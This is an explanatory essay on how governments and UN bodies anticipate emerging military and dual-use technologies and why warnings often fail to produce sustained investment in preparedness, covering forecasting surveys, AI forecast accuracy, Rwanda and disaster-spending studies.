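# Preparing for the effects of emerging technology on peace and security: from anticipation to sustained capability

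## What preparedness is, and why foresight is only part of it

Emerging technologies such as artificial intelligence (AI), gene editing, cheap drones and quantum computing can change who is able to attack whom, with what, and at what cost. Governments and international bodies respond partly with foresight. Their analysts read patents, scientific papers and battlefield reports to try to work out what may become possible. The slower part of the work is to hire and train people, buy equipment, change laws, rehearse, and keep paying for all of this in years when nothing happens.

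Foresight has a long diplomatic history. The UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security, has had science and technology on its agenda since 1988. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the Assembly agreed in 1990 that the international community should position itself better to follow technological change. Most of the difficulty lies in getting from following a change to being able to deal with it.

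### What "international peace and security" covers

The phrase "peace and security" comes from the UN Charter of 1945, in which Article 24 gives the fifteen-member Security Council primary responsibility for maintaining international peace and security. Hla Yadanar Win notes in *Re-reading Article 39 of the UN Charter in the Language of Peace* that the Charter does not define peace. In 1951 the jurist Hans Kelsen took "international peace" in its ordinary sense to mean that states were not using force against one another.

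The Council has since applied the term much more broadly. Pobjie (2021), in *COVID-19 and the Scope of the UN Security Council’s Mandate*, dates the change to January 1992, when the Council's members declared that economic, social, humanitarian and ecological instability had become a threat to peace and security. From 2001 the Council also treated terrorism, the spread of weapons of mass destruction and epidemics as threats of this kind. It called the West African Ebola outbreak of 2014 a threat to international peace and security, and in 2020 it found COVID-19 "likely to endanger" them. The UN Security Council's *Concept note UNSC open debate on cybersecurity* (2021), written for the Council's first debate on cybersecurity as a separate issue, lists earlier discussions of climate change, famine, organised crime and piracy.

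Calling something a threat to "international peace and security" carries less legal force than calling it a "threat to the peace". If the Council finds a "threat to the peace" under Article 39, it can impose sanctions or authorise force. A threat to "international peace and security" is a broader category, which Pobjie thinks probably requires a less grave and less likely danger, and the choice between the two labels is largely political. So a diplomat who says that AI-designed pathogens concern international peace and security is not necessarily calling for coercion. Hla Yadanar Win adds that the Council tends to restore peace after a conflict and does less to prevent one. If that is right, preparing is mainly up to states.

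### The technologies

The United Nations' *Current developments in science and technology and their potential impact* (2025), which the Secretary-General sent to the General Assembly in July 2025, surveys the seven fields of technology that most affect weapons and warfare. In AI and autonomy, states have tested or fielded machines that navigate and move in swarms without a pilot. In uncrewed systems, people turn commercial drones into loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target and are destroyed when they hit it. Digital technologies include the ransomware that struck healthcare and public transport in 2024. In biology and chemistry, AI tools that design proteins may let someone make a harmful agent that evades export controls. In space and aerospace, the more capable interceptors built to hit missiles above the atmosphere can also hit satellites in low orbit. Electromagnetic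 technologies let an attacker jam or fake the signals that navigation and communications depend on. Materials technologies include 3D printing, which already produces automatic firearms and can produce hardware for nuclear programmes.

Most of these technologies are dual-use, meaning they can serve both peaceful and harmful purposes. Protein design, for example, also speeds up the search for medicines. The technologies also drive one another's development. Armies jam the radio links of drones, and drone makers respond by adding AI so that the drones need no link. The United Nations observed that states discuss the technologies in many separate forums and pay less attention to how they combine. In mid-2025, no intergovernmental process was dedicated to quantum technologies and international security.

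### The terms

Anticipation is organised work to identify possible future developments and their effects, with or without estimating how likely they are. Horizon scanning, the regular and systematic search for early signs, is one form of it. Warning is the narrower task of telling a decision-maker that a specific harm may come and that something can be done about it. The statement "Quantum computers are improving quickly" is anticipation. It becomes a warning when an official tells the foreign minister that a rival may one day decrypt the cables it is recording now, and that the ministry can change its encryption.

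A capability is a particular thing an institution can do, such as identifying an unknown pathogen or cutting off a computer network. Capacity is how much of that capability a country or institution has, measured in people, money, equipment, legal powers and skill. For example, two countries may both be able to identify an unknown pathogen, but one may have a single laboratory that closes at weekends while the other has ten that are always open. UN disaster specialists use "capacity" more loosely, and the *Disaster Risk Reduction Terminology*, a glossary that the government of Dominica publishes, extends it to leadership and social relationships.

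Capacity-building is help that a country or body receives from another to develop its own capacity. The United Nations divides this help into technical equipment and infrastructure, national policies and laws, people and skills, and support for taking part in international negotiations. Support for negotiations is easy to overlook, but a state with no diplomat who understands military AI will have little say in the rules that affect it.

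A capacity gap is the difference between the capacity a country has and what it needs, or between the capacities of two countries. A country can have one kind of gap without the other. For example, a landlocked state has far less capacity to detect underwater drones than a naval power has, but it may need none.

Preparedness means having capabilities in place, staffed and tested before they are needed. The nearest official definition is in *Preparedness* (2017), from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR). It covers the knowledge and capacities that governments, organisations and individuals use to anticipate, respond to and recover from "likely, imminent or current disasters". This includes plans, stockpiles, training and exercises, as well as the institutional, legal and budgetary support behind them. Preparing for new technology requires the same support, but it is harder to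 judge which disasters are "likely". Engineers can use records of past floods to estimate the risk of another, but no such record exists for a pathogen designed with AI.

### From signal to response

An effective response to a danger depends on a chain of six links: a signal, a warning, a decision, an investment, a working capability and the response itself. The definition in *Early warning system*, from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), similarly includes preparedness and communication as well as monitoring and forecasting, so an alarm that nobody can act on is not a complete system.

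Take an invented state with three international airports, where cheap drones may soon become a threat.

- **Signal.** Analysts at the defence ministry read that armed groups abroad are modifying shop-bought drones. They study armies, and nobody among them thinks of civil airports.
- **Warning.** Suppose somebody does. The paper that reaches the cabinet states that "drone risks are growing". It names no harm and no remedy, so it is not yet a warning.
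- **Decision.** A better paper follows. The transport minister takes it for a police matter, and the interior minister takes it for an aviation matter.
- **Investment.** The cabinet settles the quarrel and buys detection radars, with money for the equipment and one year of operators.
- **Working capability.** The radars arrive two years later. By then the operators' contracts have lapsed, the law still forbids airport police to jam a radio signal, and the newest drones steer themselves and ignore jamming anyway.
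- **Response.** The state repairs all of that. Then a drone appears at two in the morning, and the control tower and the police find that they have never agreed on who may close the runway.

One broken link is enough to leave the airport open to attack. If each of the six links held nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about 53 per cent of the time. Perfect signals and warnings would raise that to about 66 per cent. The remaining failures would come from the four later links, which better forecasting would not strengthen. These figures are invented and assume that all the links are equally strong. If useful warnings came only three times in ten, forecasting would be the first thing to improve.

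In practice, failures can start very early. The Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in 2025 shocked policymakers in Washington. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, point out that it did not shock most AI researchers, because publications, patents and commercial activity had shown China's progress as it happened. Officials did not talk to the researchers often enough, so this public evidence did not lead to a warning.

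### Who does the work

UN bodies work mostly on the first two links. The Office for Disarmament Affairs prepares the Secretary-General's technology report, a task assigned by the United Nations' *Action 27(e)*. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), a think tank, studies particular technologies and trains officials. It had 44 voluntary donors in 2025, according to UNIDIR's *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026). Two groups of advisers look further ahead. The Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters has 2045 as its horizon, according to the United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2025), and the UN Scientific Advisory Board used input from 192 scientists and technologists for its *Horizon Scanning 2026* (2026).

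Treaty organisations, where they exist, go further towards sustained capability. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons helps laboratories around the world build and maintain their skill in chemical analysis, and in 2023 it opened its own technology centre. The treaty against biological weapons has much less institutional support, and in mid-2025 its members were still working to set up a mechanism for scientific advice.

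National governments make the decisions and provide the money. Ministries of defence, health, interior and transport hold most of the legal powers, finance ministries control the budgets, and national laboratories do the testing and identification. In some countries, public bodies called AI safety institutes have assessed whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon.

Companies have begun similar assessments of their own models, and they also see attacks on their products and networks at first hand. In a Security Council debate in November 2026, a Microsoft executive said that attackers can now turn a newly found software flaw into a working attack in less than 24 hours, according to *India warns against terrorists deploying emerging technologies*, a report by the Indian news agency IANS. No ministry can recruit and train a response team in a day, so it can only rely on one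 it already has.

The work is therefore awkwardly divided, because the people who first see a danger seldom control the budget for responding to it.

### The central claim and two doubts about it

Anticipation without sustained investment leaves states exposed. Sustained investment is spending that continues after the first purchase or the most recent crisis and covers staff, upkeep, renewal and practice. Every capability has a lead time between the decision to build it and the point when it works. If a warning gives one year's notice and the lead time is three years, a government that starts building that day will be two years late, however accurate the warning was. Capabilities also decay as operators leave, software ages and adversaries change their methods.

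Langan Riekhof and Lin come close to this position. They argue that forecasting must go together with concrete preparation, and quote the investor Warren Buffett: "Predicting rain doesn’t count; building arks does". One of their examples is Ukraine, whose resistance in 2022 surprised most outside observers because they had overlooked eight years of preparation since the invasion of 2014. Their practical advice is mostly about organisation. They recommend expert teams, an official contrarian, rehearsed plans, early rules for new technologies and arrangements for informing the public. This supports the case for preparing, but it is weaker evidence that governments must keep funding it at a steady rate, which needs separate evidence.

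One doubt about the claim is that warnings are often poor. American intelligence expected the first Soviet atomic bomb at least five years later than it came, and in 2002 it judged that Iraq had weapons programmes that invading forces could not find. Excitement about new technology makes warnings less reliable. Robin Geiss, the director of the UN's disarmament research institute, told the Security Council in 2024 that media hype often arrives before sound scientific knowledge, according to the United Nations' *At Security Council Briefing, Experts Voice Concern over Impact of Scientific Developments* (2024). Some weapons fall short of even their backers' expectations. States have cut their spending on railguns, which fire projectiles by electromagnetic force, because the guns need a very large power supply and components that can withstand the strain. A country that had built defences against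 railguns because of early reports would have gained little from the spending.

The other doubt, which would remain even if the warnings were honest and competent, is that money spent on an unlikely danger cannot be spent on clinics, schools or dangers already present. Suppose a capability costs 10 million dollars a year and would halve the losses from an attack that would otherwise cause 2 billion dollars of damage. On average, it pays for itself only if the chance of such an attack is above 1 per cent a year. A government may reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid a catastrophe, as a householder does with fire insurance, but there is a limit to how much more. With a new technology, competent experts' estimates of the yearly chance of an attack can include both 3 per cent, at which the capability is well worth its cost, and 0.3 per cent, at which the money is better spent on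 a clinic.

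## Watching for new technologies and judging what the forecasts are worth

Analysts have few past attacks involving new technologies on which to base estimates such as 3 per cent or 0.3 per cent, so they rely mainly on horizon scanning, expert surveys and scenario exercises. Officials often expect one of these methods to provide what only another can, such as a date from a horizon scan or a probability from a scenario exercise.

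### How the methods work

Horizon scanning begins with a decision about what to watch for, such as anything that would make nerve agents easier to produce. A small team then checks the same sources at fixed intervals: patents, scientific papers, company announcements and reports from wars. The team discards what is old or implausible, asks specialists about the rest and writes a short note on each remaining item. This produces a watch list, usually without probabilities, and many items on it will come to nothing. Scanning suits an institution that does not yet know which questions to ask. It has to be continuous because the useful sign is often a change from one quarter's list to the next.

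The organisers of an expert survey first define each technology and effect they will ask about. They then choose a panel, ask every member the same questions and collect the answers as numbers. In a Delphi survey, the experts also see one another's anonymous answers and may revise their own. The result is an average and a spread that shows how far the experts disagree. A survey makes sense for a clear question that no data can settle, such as what year a laser weapon will be ready for battle.

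In a scenario exercise, the organisers write several accounts of how events might go. Officials then play through them, making the decisions they would make in office while the organisers feed them new information. Nobody has to estimate how likely each account is. The organisers record what the participants could not do or agree on, such as who may close a runway. Exercises are the better choice when several technologies may interact, or when the uncertainty is about the institution's own response.

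### A survey of thirty experts

*Negative Multiplicity* (Favaro, Renic and Kühn, 2022), published by the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy at the University of Hamburg (IFSH), is an unusually detailed survey of this kind. It reports the views of 30 experts, surveyed in autumn 2021, on twelve military technologies. Four were uses of AI, two were uses of quantum technology, and the other six were anti-satellite weapons, hypersonic weapons, directed-energy weapons such as lasers, physical human enhancement, cognitive human enhancement, and synthetic biology.

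Experts were asked 54 questions about each technology. In nine, they rated its maturity in the United States, Russia and China for 2021, 2030 and 2040, on a scale from 1 (basic principles observed) to 9 (system proven in operation). Six open questions covered what was driving or blocking development in each country. In the remaining 39, experts scored possible effects from 0 to 5. Most of these questions were paired so that an expert could record that a technology would both help and harm.

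The effects fell under three headings. *Arms race stability* means states have no incentive to enlarge or improve their nuclear forces. *Crisis stability* means they have no incentive to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. *Humanitarian principles* are the legal and moral limits on force, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants.

The experts returned about 8,000 numerical scores. They could skip technologies they did not know well, and the total implies that roughly 14 of the 30 experts scored each technology on average. The researchers then used an algorithm called k-means to group technologies with similar scores. It treats each technology as a point in a space with 48 dimensions, one for each numerical question. The algorithm starts with a chosen number of centres, in this case five. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its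 points, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. In November 2021 the researchers discussed the first results with the experts in small groups.

The experts expected all twelve technologies to be deployable in all three countries by 2040, but only half of the technologies by 2030. They expected hypersonic and directed-energy weapons to mature especially fast before 2030. They thought every technology would weaken at least one of the three outcomes, and six would weaken all three: anti-satellite, hypersonic and directed-energy weapons, and AI for weapons, cyber operations and information warfare. Synthetic biology scored worst on humanitarian principles by a wide margin, because an infectious agent would infect soldiers and civilians alike. The experts were more hopeful about AI and quantum technology for command and surveillance, which could calm a crisis by giving leaders a clearer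 view of it.

The most useful result was the grouping of anti-satellite weapons, hypersonic weapons, directed-energy weapons and AI for information warfare, which the experts scored alike although they have almost no engineering in common. According to the experts' comments, each could blind or confuse a government trying to work out whether it is under attack. A defence ministry with a separate team for each technology could easily miss this shared effect. Favaro and colleagues recommend scenario exercises to study combinations of technologies, which their own questions could not capture because each covered only one technology.

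The dates are less trustworthy. The survey offered 2040 as its last year, and the experts placed everything before it. The researchers suspect anchoring, the tendency to give answers close to a figure supplied in the question. For almost all the technologies, the experts also agreed more about the future than about the present. This is because the scale stops at 9, which leaves little room for disagreement once everybody expects a technology to be near the top. For AI in cyber operations, the spread of answers for both 2030 and 2040 was zero.

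All 30 experts worked in Western Europe or North America, though two thirds of the maturity ratings concerned Russia and China. They also answered during the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have affected their scores for synthetic biology, and before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The survey is a good guide to what Western specialists feared in 2021 and why, but it is unreliable on when the technologies will mature.

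### What the United Nations can set in motion

The Secretary-General produces the technology report at the General Assembly's repeated request. For each field, the report describes recent developments and the negotiations that already deal with them, drawing heavily on UNIDIR's studies. Every member state receives the same 17-page report under a regular agenda item and can respond by proposing a resolution or new talks, but none is required to.

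UNIDIR has begun to scan between these reports. Its Science and Technology Watchtower, a three-year project with European Union support, started in October 2025. It covers weapons of mass destruction, conventional arms, and information and communication technologies. UNIDIR (2026) planned three expert networks, on conventional arms and ammunition, nuclear weapons, and chemical and biological weapons. Their members are to exchange findings, test monitoring methods and publish periodic assessments. None of the networks is specifically for digital technologies, although the project covers them. Through the Watchtower, UNIDIR can tell diplomats about a change while it is still small, but it cannot require a company or a laboratory to disclose anything. Unless a donor renews the project, the scanning will stop in 2028.

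The Security Council has far greater powers but has not used them in this area. On 21 October 2024, under Switzerland's presidency, it met to discuss how to anticipate the effects of scientific developments. The meeting led to its first presidential statement on the subject, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and risks of science for peace and security*. In the *Statement by the President of the Security Council* (2024), members recognised that converging sciences may bring an unprecedented acceleration in capabilities this decade, and committed to taking scientific advances into account "more systematically, where appropriate". They created no body, set no deadline and assigned no money. Diplomats can cite the statement when they ask for another briefing, but it has little other use.

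AI also has a scientific panel, which the General Assembly established in 2025 with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. This panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), published its preliminary report in July 2026, and governments received the findings that month at a UN conference in Geneva. The United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027. The panel can issue shorter briefs on urgent issues. It can also give small foreign ministries the same evidence that large ones have, which matters because most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most advanced models themselves.

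The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI may not prescribe policy, and the Assembly confined it to non-military matters. It therefore leaves out autonomous weapons and military uses of AI, which are central to peace and security. The panel may still study terrorists and other non-state groups. It found that AI is lowering the expertise they need for biological weapons, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. It gives no figure for how much a government should spend on biodefence.

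### How the forecasts have fared

A 2018 review by Kott and Perconti, cited by Favaro and colleagues, checked forecasts made in the 1990s about the military technology of 2020 and judged them relatively accurate. The forecasts were better for technologies with physical effects than for those that gather or process information, which include AI. Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 predictions about when AI would reach various levels of capability and found that the experts contradicted one another and did no better than non-experts.

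Recent AI forecasts have mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of them, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting political events, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. Developments they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

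| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
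| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026, though formal validation could take several years |

Todd traces his errors to two causes. In early 2025 he could not tell whether a recent speed-up would last, so he chose a forecast between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how test scores grow. Low scores tend to multiply rather than rise by a fixed number of points, so the same progress that takes a model from 2 to 4 per cent should be expected to take it from 10 to 20, not from 10 to 12.

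Most of the five misses in the table reflect the same underlying acceleration, so they are not separate pieces of evidence. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. So they misjudged what the machines could do more than how quickly society would change. Security planners have to watch both capabilities and social change, because a few capable attackers can do great harm long before a technology shows up in economic statistics.

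A second test comes from a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, which Todd joined in 2025. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel answered questions between 20 April and 11 May 2026. One question was how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, AI would complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, with the survey still open and almost eight months of the year left, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, close to both medians.

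The panel was much more cautious about the distant future. The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an affordable system that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Because those dates depend on that condition, the experts' figures imply roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050. The experts' middle range ran from 2039 to 2065, long enough for a government to build, wear out and replace most of its equipment.

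In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported on a survey of 46 biosecurity experts and 22 leading forecasters, who thought that recent AI capabilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times more likely. Most of the experts had not expected AI to reach one critical threshold until 2030, but it had already reached it in early 2025.

AI has made skilled forecasting cheap. The Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. In a separate match, ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI systems by a margin too small to distinguish from luck (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A ministry that could never afford a team of superforecasters can now get forecasts on hundreds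 of questions a day.

But the contests mostly test forecasts of events a few months away, while a laboratory or a trained unit may take years to build. Ministries also need conditional forecasts, such as how much a new detection network would reduce the chance of a successful attack. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year ago, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts interviewed for that piece expected gradual improvement but could not say how good the systems are now.

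### Collingridge's dilemma

Even an excellent forecaster faces the problem David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A government can steer a technology easily early in its life, when it does not yet know what the effects will be. By the time the effects are plain, firms, armies and ordinary users have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

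The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes a related problem, which it calls the evidence dilemma. Policymakers need evidence to decide, but by the time they have it, it may be too late. The panel's report also contains a clear example of the late stage. Once a developer has released a powerful model for anyone to download, nobody can withdraw it, so a government that waits for proof of misuse can only deal with the consequences.

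The dilemma is weaker in some cases, because control can become easier with time. A state that is ahead has little reason to accept limits until its rivals catch up. Favaro and colleagues think control could become easier in this way for hypersonic weapons, though they fear that the chance for preventive agreements is closing. The United States and the Soviet Union already knew how to build missile defences when they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972, but until then they had lacked a shared interest in limiting them.

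Collingridge was also writing about steering a technology, which is harder than preparing for it. A health ministry cannot decide how protein-design software will develop in other countries, but it can train people to identify unknown pathogens, a skill that will be useful whether the next outbreak comes from a laboratory or an animal. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. This favours staff with general skills over equipment that works against only one threat, and it leads towards planning that does not depend on forecasts.

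### Marks of useful anticipation

Forecasts will continue to be wrong by years, so their value depends a good deal on the information that comes with them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the median expert on its panel gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70 per cent. These numbers are alarming, but no minister could act on them without also knowing the kind of attack, the remedy and how long the remedy would take.

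A useful forecast gives both the expected date of a danger and the time needed to prepare for it. Suppose a health ministry needs three years to build laboratories that can identify engineered pathogens, and experts expect the danger in 2030. The ministry must start by 2027. If it had followed that schedule for the biosecurity threshold that was crossed in early 2025, its laboratories would have opened about five years late. An official who has both figures can at least see how large a forecasting error the plan could tolerate.

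The forecast also needs a *named owner*, an official with the authority to act who must reply in writing by a fixed date. In the airport example, the transport and interior ministers each thought the drones were the other's responsibility, and a more accurate forecast would not have changed that. UNIDIR's networks or the scientific panel could help a government estimate a lead time, but only the government can appoint the owner.

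Finally, the forecast needs a link to a *budget decision*. It should reach the finance ministry before the budget closes, with a cost and an agreed trigger for requesting the money. For the laboratories, the trigger might be a published test in which an AI system helps novices complete a dangerous step in making a pathogen. If the scanning team sees such a result in 2026, the owner asks for the money that year.

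## Why sound warnings often bring no investment

The finance minister can refuse the health ministry's request for laboratories even if it arrives before the budget closes, with a date, a cost and a named official behind it. Scholars of war and diplomacy use the term "warning-response problem" for cases in which leaders receive a warning, have time to act on it, and do little or nothing. Most of their evidence comes from massacres, natural disasters and epidemics, because governments have a longer record of warnings about those than about new technology.

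### Why leaders hold back

Alexander George and Jane Holl set out the standard account in *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (1997), a paper for the Carnegie Commission on Preventing Deadly Conflict. They argued that earlier detection would not by itself bring earlier action, because leaders may discount a warning for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy.

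An early warning arrives while the danger still looks small and the evidence is ambiguous. Leaders who wait will know more next month, and the delay appears harmless. Acting on a false alarm wastes money and damages their credibility, and after several false alarms they will trust the next warning less. Accepting a warning may also mean dropping a policy they have defended in public or starting a commitment with no clear end, so it is easier to doubt the analysts. Meanwhile, they are already busy with current crises.

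George and Holl argued that a critic who calls a disaster a "missed opportunity" has to show that a useful measure existed, that leaders could have taken it at the time, and that it would probably have worked.

Nearly three decades later, researchers at New York University's Center on International Cooperation see much the same behaviour around systems that track the risk of armed conflict. In *Warning Without Response*, Monnier, Benett and colleagues write that even systems that work well rarely lead to timely political action. Governments and donors first ask for more data and more certainty. Mandates are ambiguous, and nobody has agreed in advance which warnings should trigger which responses. Some systems detect the start of violence without explaining its causes, so officials who want to help do not know what to do.

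In some places, the obstacle is that no team is ready to act on a warning. A government without such a team has little use for warnings and little reason to listen to them. Failing to invest after one warning therefore makes the next one easier to ignore.

Monnier and colleagues also cite a 2024 International Monetary Fund paper, according to which a dollar spent on preventing conflict returns between $26 and $75 in countries that have not yet had one, and as much as $103 in countries that have. If those figures are even roughly right, leaders are passing up very large returns. But donors must decide without knowing which of about 40 fragile states will need the money or which project there will work, and the ratio does not account for that uncertainty.

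### Were the warnings about Rwanda clear?

All of this assumes the warnings were good. The case people cite most often is Rwanda, where extremists killed at least 500,000 people in 1994, most of them from the Tutsi minority. In Good Authority (2015), a writer who had lived there before the genocide argued that warnings had been ample but governments had lacked the political will to act.

Two warnings support this view. The New Republic quotes General Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN peacekeepers, as reporting in February 1994 that a single spark could have "catastrophic consequences". At about that time, Belgium's foreign ministry wrote to the United Nations that failing to strengthen Dallaire's force could lead to a "new bloodbath".

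Christoph Meyer, a professor at King's College London, had noticed that after almost every disaster the media report that leaders ignored excellent warnings, according to King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019). He doubted this general pattern because he found it odd that nobody had acted on the warnings if they were really so plentiful and so good. With two colleagues, he went back to the documents that other writers had cited on Rwanda.

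Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019), in *(Mis-)identifying Warnings and the Problem of Hindsight Bias*, distinguish warnings from indications, which are facts that point towards trouble, such as a shipment of arms. Most of the sources they checked contained no warning, and together the sources gave a more ambiguous picture than the standard account suggests. They think hindsight bias explains part of the difference. Once people know the outcome, they remember the signs that pointed to it and forget those that pointed elsewhere.

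The surviving messages vary in this respect. Dallaire's sentence about a spark conveys alarm but names no particular harm. An American diplomat who served in Kigali recalled in The Foreign Service Journal (2019) that the embassy had warned Washington of massive political violence, but more from intuition than hard data, and without foreseeing its scale. The Belgian letter is better because it names both a harm and a remedy. A cable that Dallaire sent in January 1994 does the same. In it, he passed on an informant's account of preparations to kill Tutsis and announced that he would seize hidden weapons, but UN headquarters told him not to.

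So Meyer, De Franco and Otto are probably right about most of the documents, and the standard account about a few important ones. They conclude only that unpersuasive communication was no less of a problem than weak will or ability, so weak will could still have been a serious problem.

The dispute matters because the remedies differ. A government should hire better analysts and teach them to write for ministers if warnings are mostly vague, but that spending will achieve little if leaders mostly have no wish to act. Meyer sees one benefit in either case, which is that the public can hold an official to account for rejecting a clear claim from a trustworthy source. Both problems were present in Rwanda, so that case can't be used to tell which is larger. A better test is a danger that leaders already accept as real, because any remaining failure to prepare must have another cause.

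### What voters reward

American natural disasters come close to such a test because nobody doubts that hurricanes and floods will return. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) examined whether voters reward presidents for preparing for these disasters.

They combined records of votes, federal spending and disaster damage for the 3,141 US counties, covering the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They used the programme code on each federal payment to separate relief from preparedness. Relief was mostly direct payments, for example to farmers who had lost their crops. Preparedness included flood protection, firefighter training and earthquake planning, and they counted government spending on it in the three years before each election.

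They then compared each county with itself over time and subtracted the national swing in each election, which economists call county and year fixed effects. Neither a county that always votes Republican nor a year when the whole country turns against the president can then distort the result.

Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but, on average, not for preparedness spending. Yet each dollar spent on preparedness reduced later damage by more than $7 within a single election cycle, and by about $15 over all future years. Much of the benefit arrived before the next election, when the president's party could in principle have claimed credit for it.

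Healy and Malhotra suggest several reasons for the difference without deciding between them. A relief cheque goes to one household, while a levee protects everyone behind it, including people who would never have noticed the danger. Television crews film rescues much more often than drainage works. The benefit of preparation may come only after the president has left office, and some voters may care little about later years. Even an attentive voter cannot see how bad the flood would have been without the levee.

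Better information might fix some of this. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a study in the journal *Political Behavior* that attributed opposition to such spending to missing information or misconceptions rather than to a lack of experience with disasters. Defences against new weapons are harder to explain to the public, because a government that advertises what its sensors can detect also reveals to attackers what the sensors miss.

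The study is a limited guide to new technology. Other changes in a county may have coincided with the spending, so the study provides weaker evidence than an experiment would. The $15 is an average for American natural disasters, which have a long record, and nobody can calculate an equivalent for engineered pathogens. The finding about voters is probably more relevant to new technology than the ratio is, because most of the suggested reasons for it apply to any harm that does not happen.

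### When preparing pays

A government that wanted only to reduce its country's losses could use a simple rule. It should prepare if

*p × s × L > C*

where *p* is the yearly probability of the event, *s* is the share of the loss that preparation would avoid, *L* is the loss without preparation, and *C* is the yearly cost of the capability.

Suppose an attack would cost the country $20 billion, and a capability costing $50 million a year would avoid 30 per cent of that, or $6 billion. If the chance of an attack is 1 per cent a year, the capability saves an average of $60 million a year, which justifies its cost. At 0.5 per cent, the average saving falls to $30 million, which is less than the capability costs. The average saving equals the cost when the chance is about 0.83 per cent a year, or one attack every 120 years.

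| Yearly probability | Average saving per year | Saving minus cost | Chance of no attack in 4 years | Chance of no attack in 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $30 million | –$20 million | 98% | 82% |
| 0.83% | $50 million | 0 | 97% | 72% |
| 1% | $60 million | +$10 million | 96% | 67% |
| 2% | $120 million | +$70 million | 92% | 45% |

If the chance of an attack is 1 per cent a year, a leader with a four-year term has a 96 per cent chance of leaving office without seeing one. She will then have spent $200 million with no visible result. Even if an attack does happen, she may get little thanks. Preparation cuts the loss from $20 billion to $14 billion, but voters will see a $14 billion disaster during her term and not the $6 billion that preparation saved.

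The country, however, will still be there in 40 years, and over that period it has a one-in-three chance of being attacked. This is the usual political explanation for neglect, and it fits what Healy and Malhotra found.

But on the same figures, declining to invest can also be a sound decision. At a probability of 1 per cent, the country gains on average only $10 million a year by preparing, and that gain disappears if the experts have overestimated the probability by a fifth. With new technologies, they can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The budget is also limited, and each dollar spent on preparing returns $1.20. If a vaccination programme returns $2 for each dollar, the finance minister should fund it first, unless the country is strongly averse to catastrophe. These arguments would not justify neglecting American flood protection if it really returned about $15 for each dollar.

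A warning affects this sum only by changing the probability of an attack. Suppose the chance of an attack is 0.5 per cent in an average year, which is too low to justify the spending. Suppose also that the country's analysts issue a warning at the start of 80 per cent of years with an attack and 20 per cent of years without one. In a year with a warning, the chance of an attack is then about 2 per cent. Preparing is worth $120 million that year and costs $50 million, so the minister should act.

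About 98 in every 100 of those warnings will still be false alarms. A minister who has seen five false alarms will feel entitled to ignore the sixth warning, but she will be wrong to do so. George and Holl's worry about false alarms is therefore serious even when the analysts do good work.

If the analysts are vaguer, and warn in five of ten years with an attack and four of ten years without one, their warning raises the chance of an attack to only about 0.6 per cent. Preparing is then worth $37 million, and the minister is right to keep the money. Meyer, De Franco and Otto describe this situation, in which the warning itself does not justify a response. The example is generous in assuming that a government can buy the capability for a single year, since few laboratories or trained units can be bought that way.

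### The United Kingdom before COVID-19

Before 2020, the United Kingdom's government had accepted that a pandemic was a threat, measured the risk and rehearsed its response. Baroness Hallett chairs the public inquiry into the country's handling of COVID-19 and had legal powers to demand documents and sworn testimony. *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024) reconstructs the years before the outbreak from more than 200 witness statements and some 18,000 documents.

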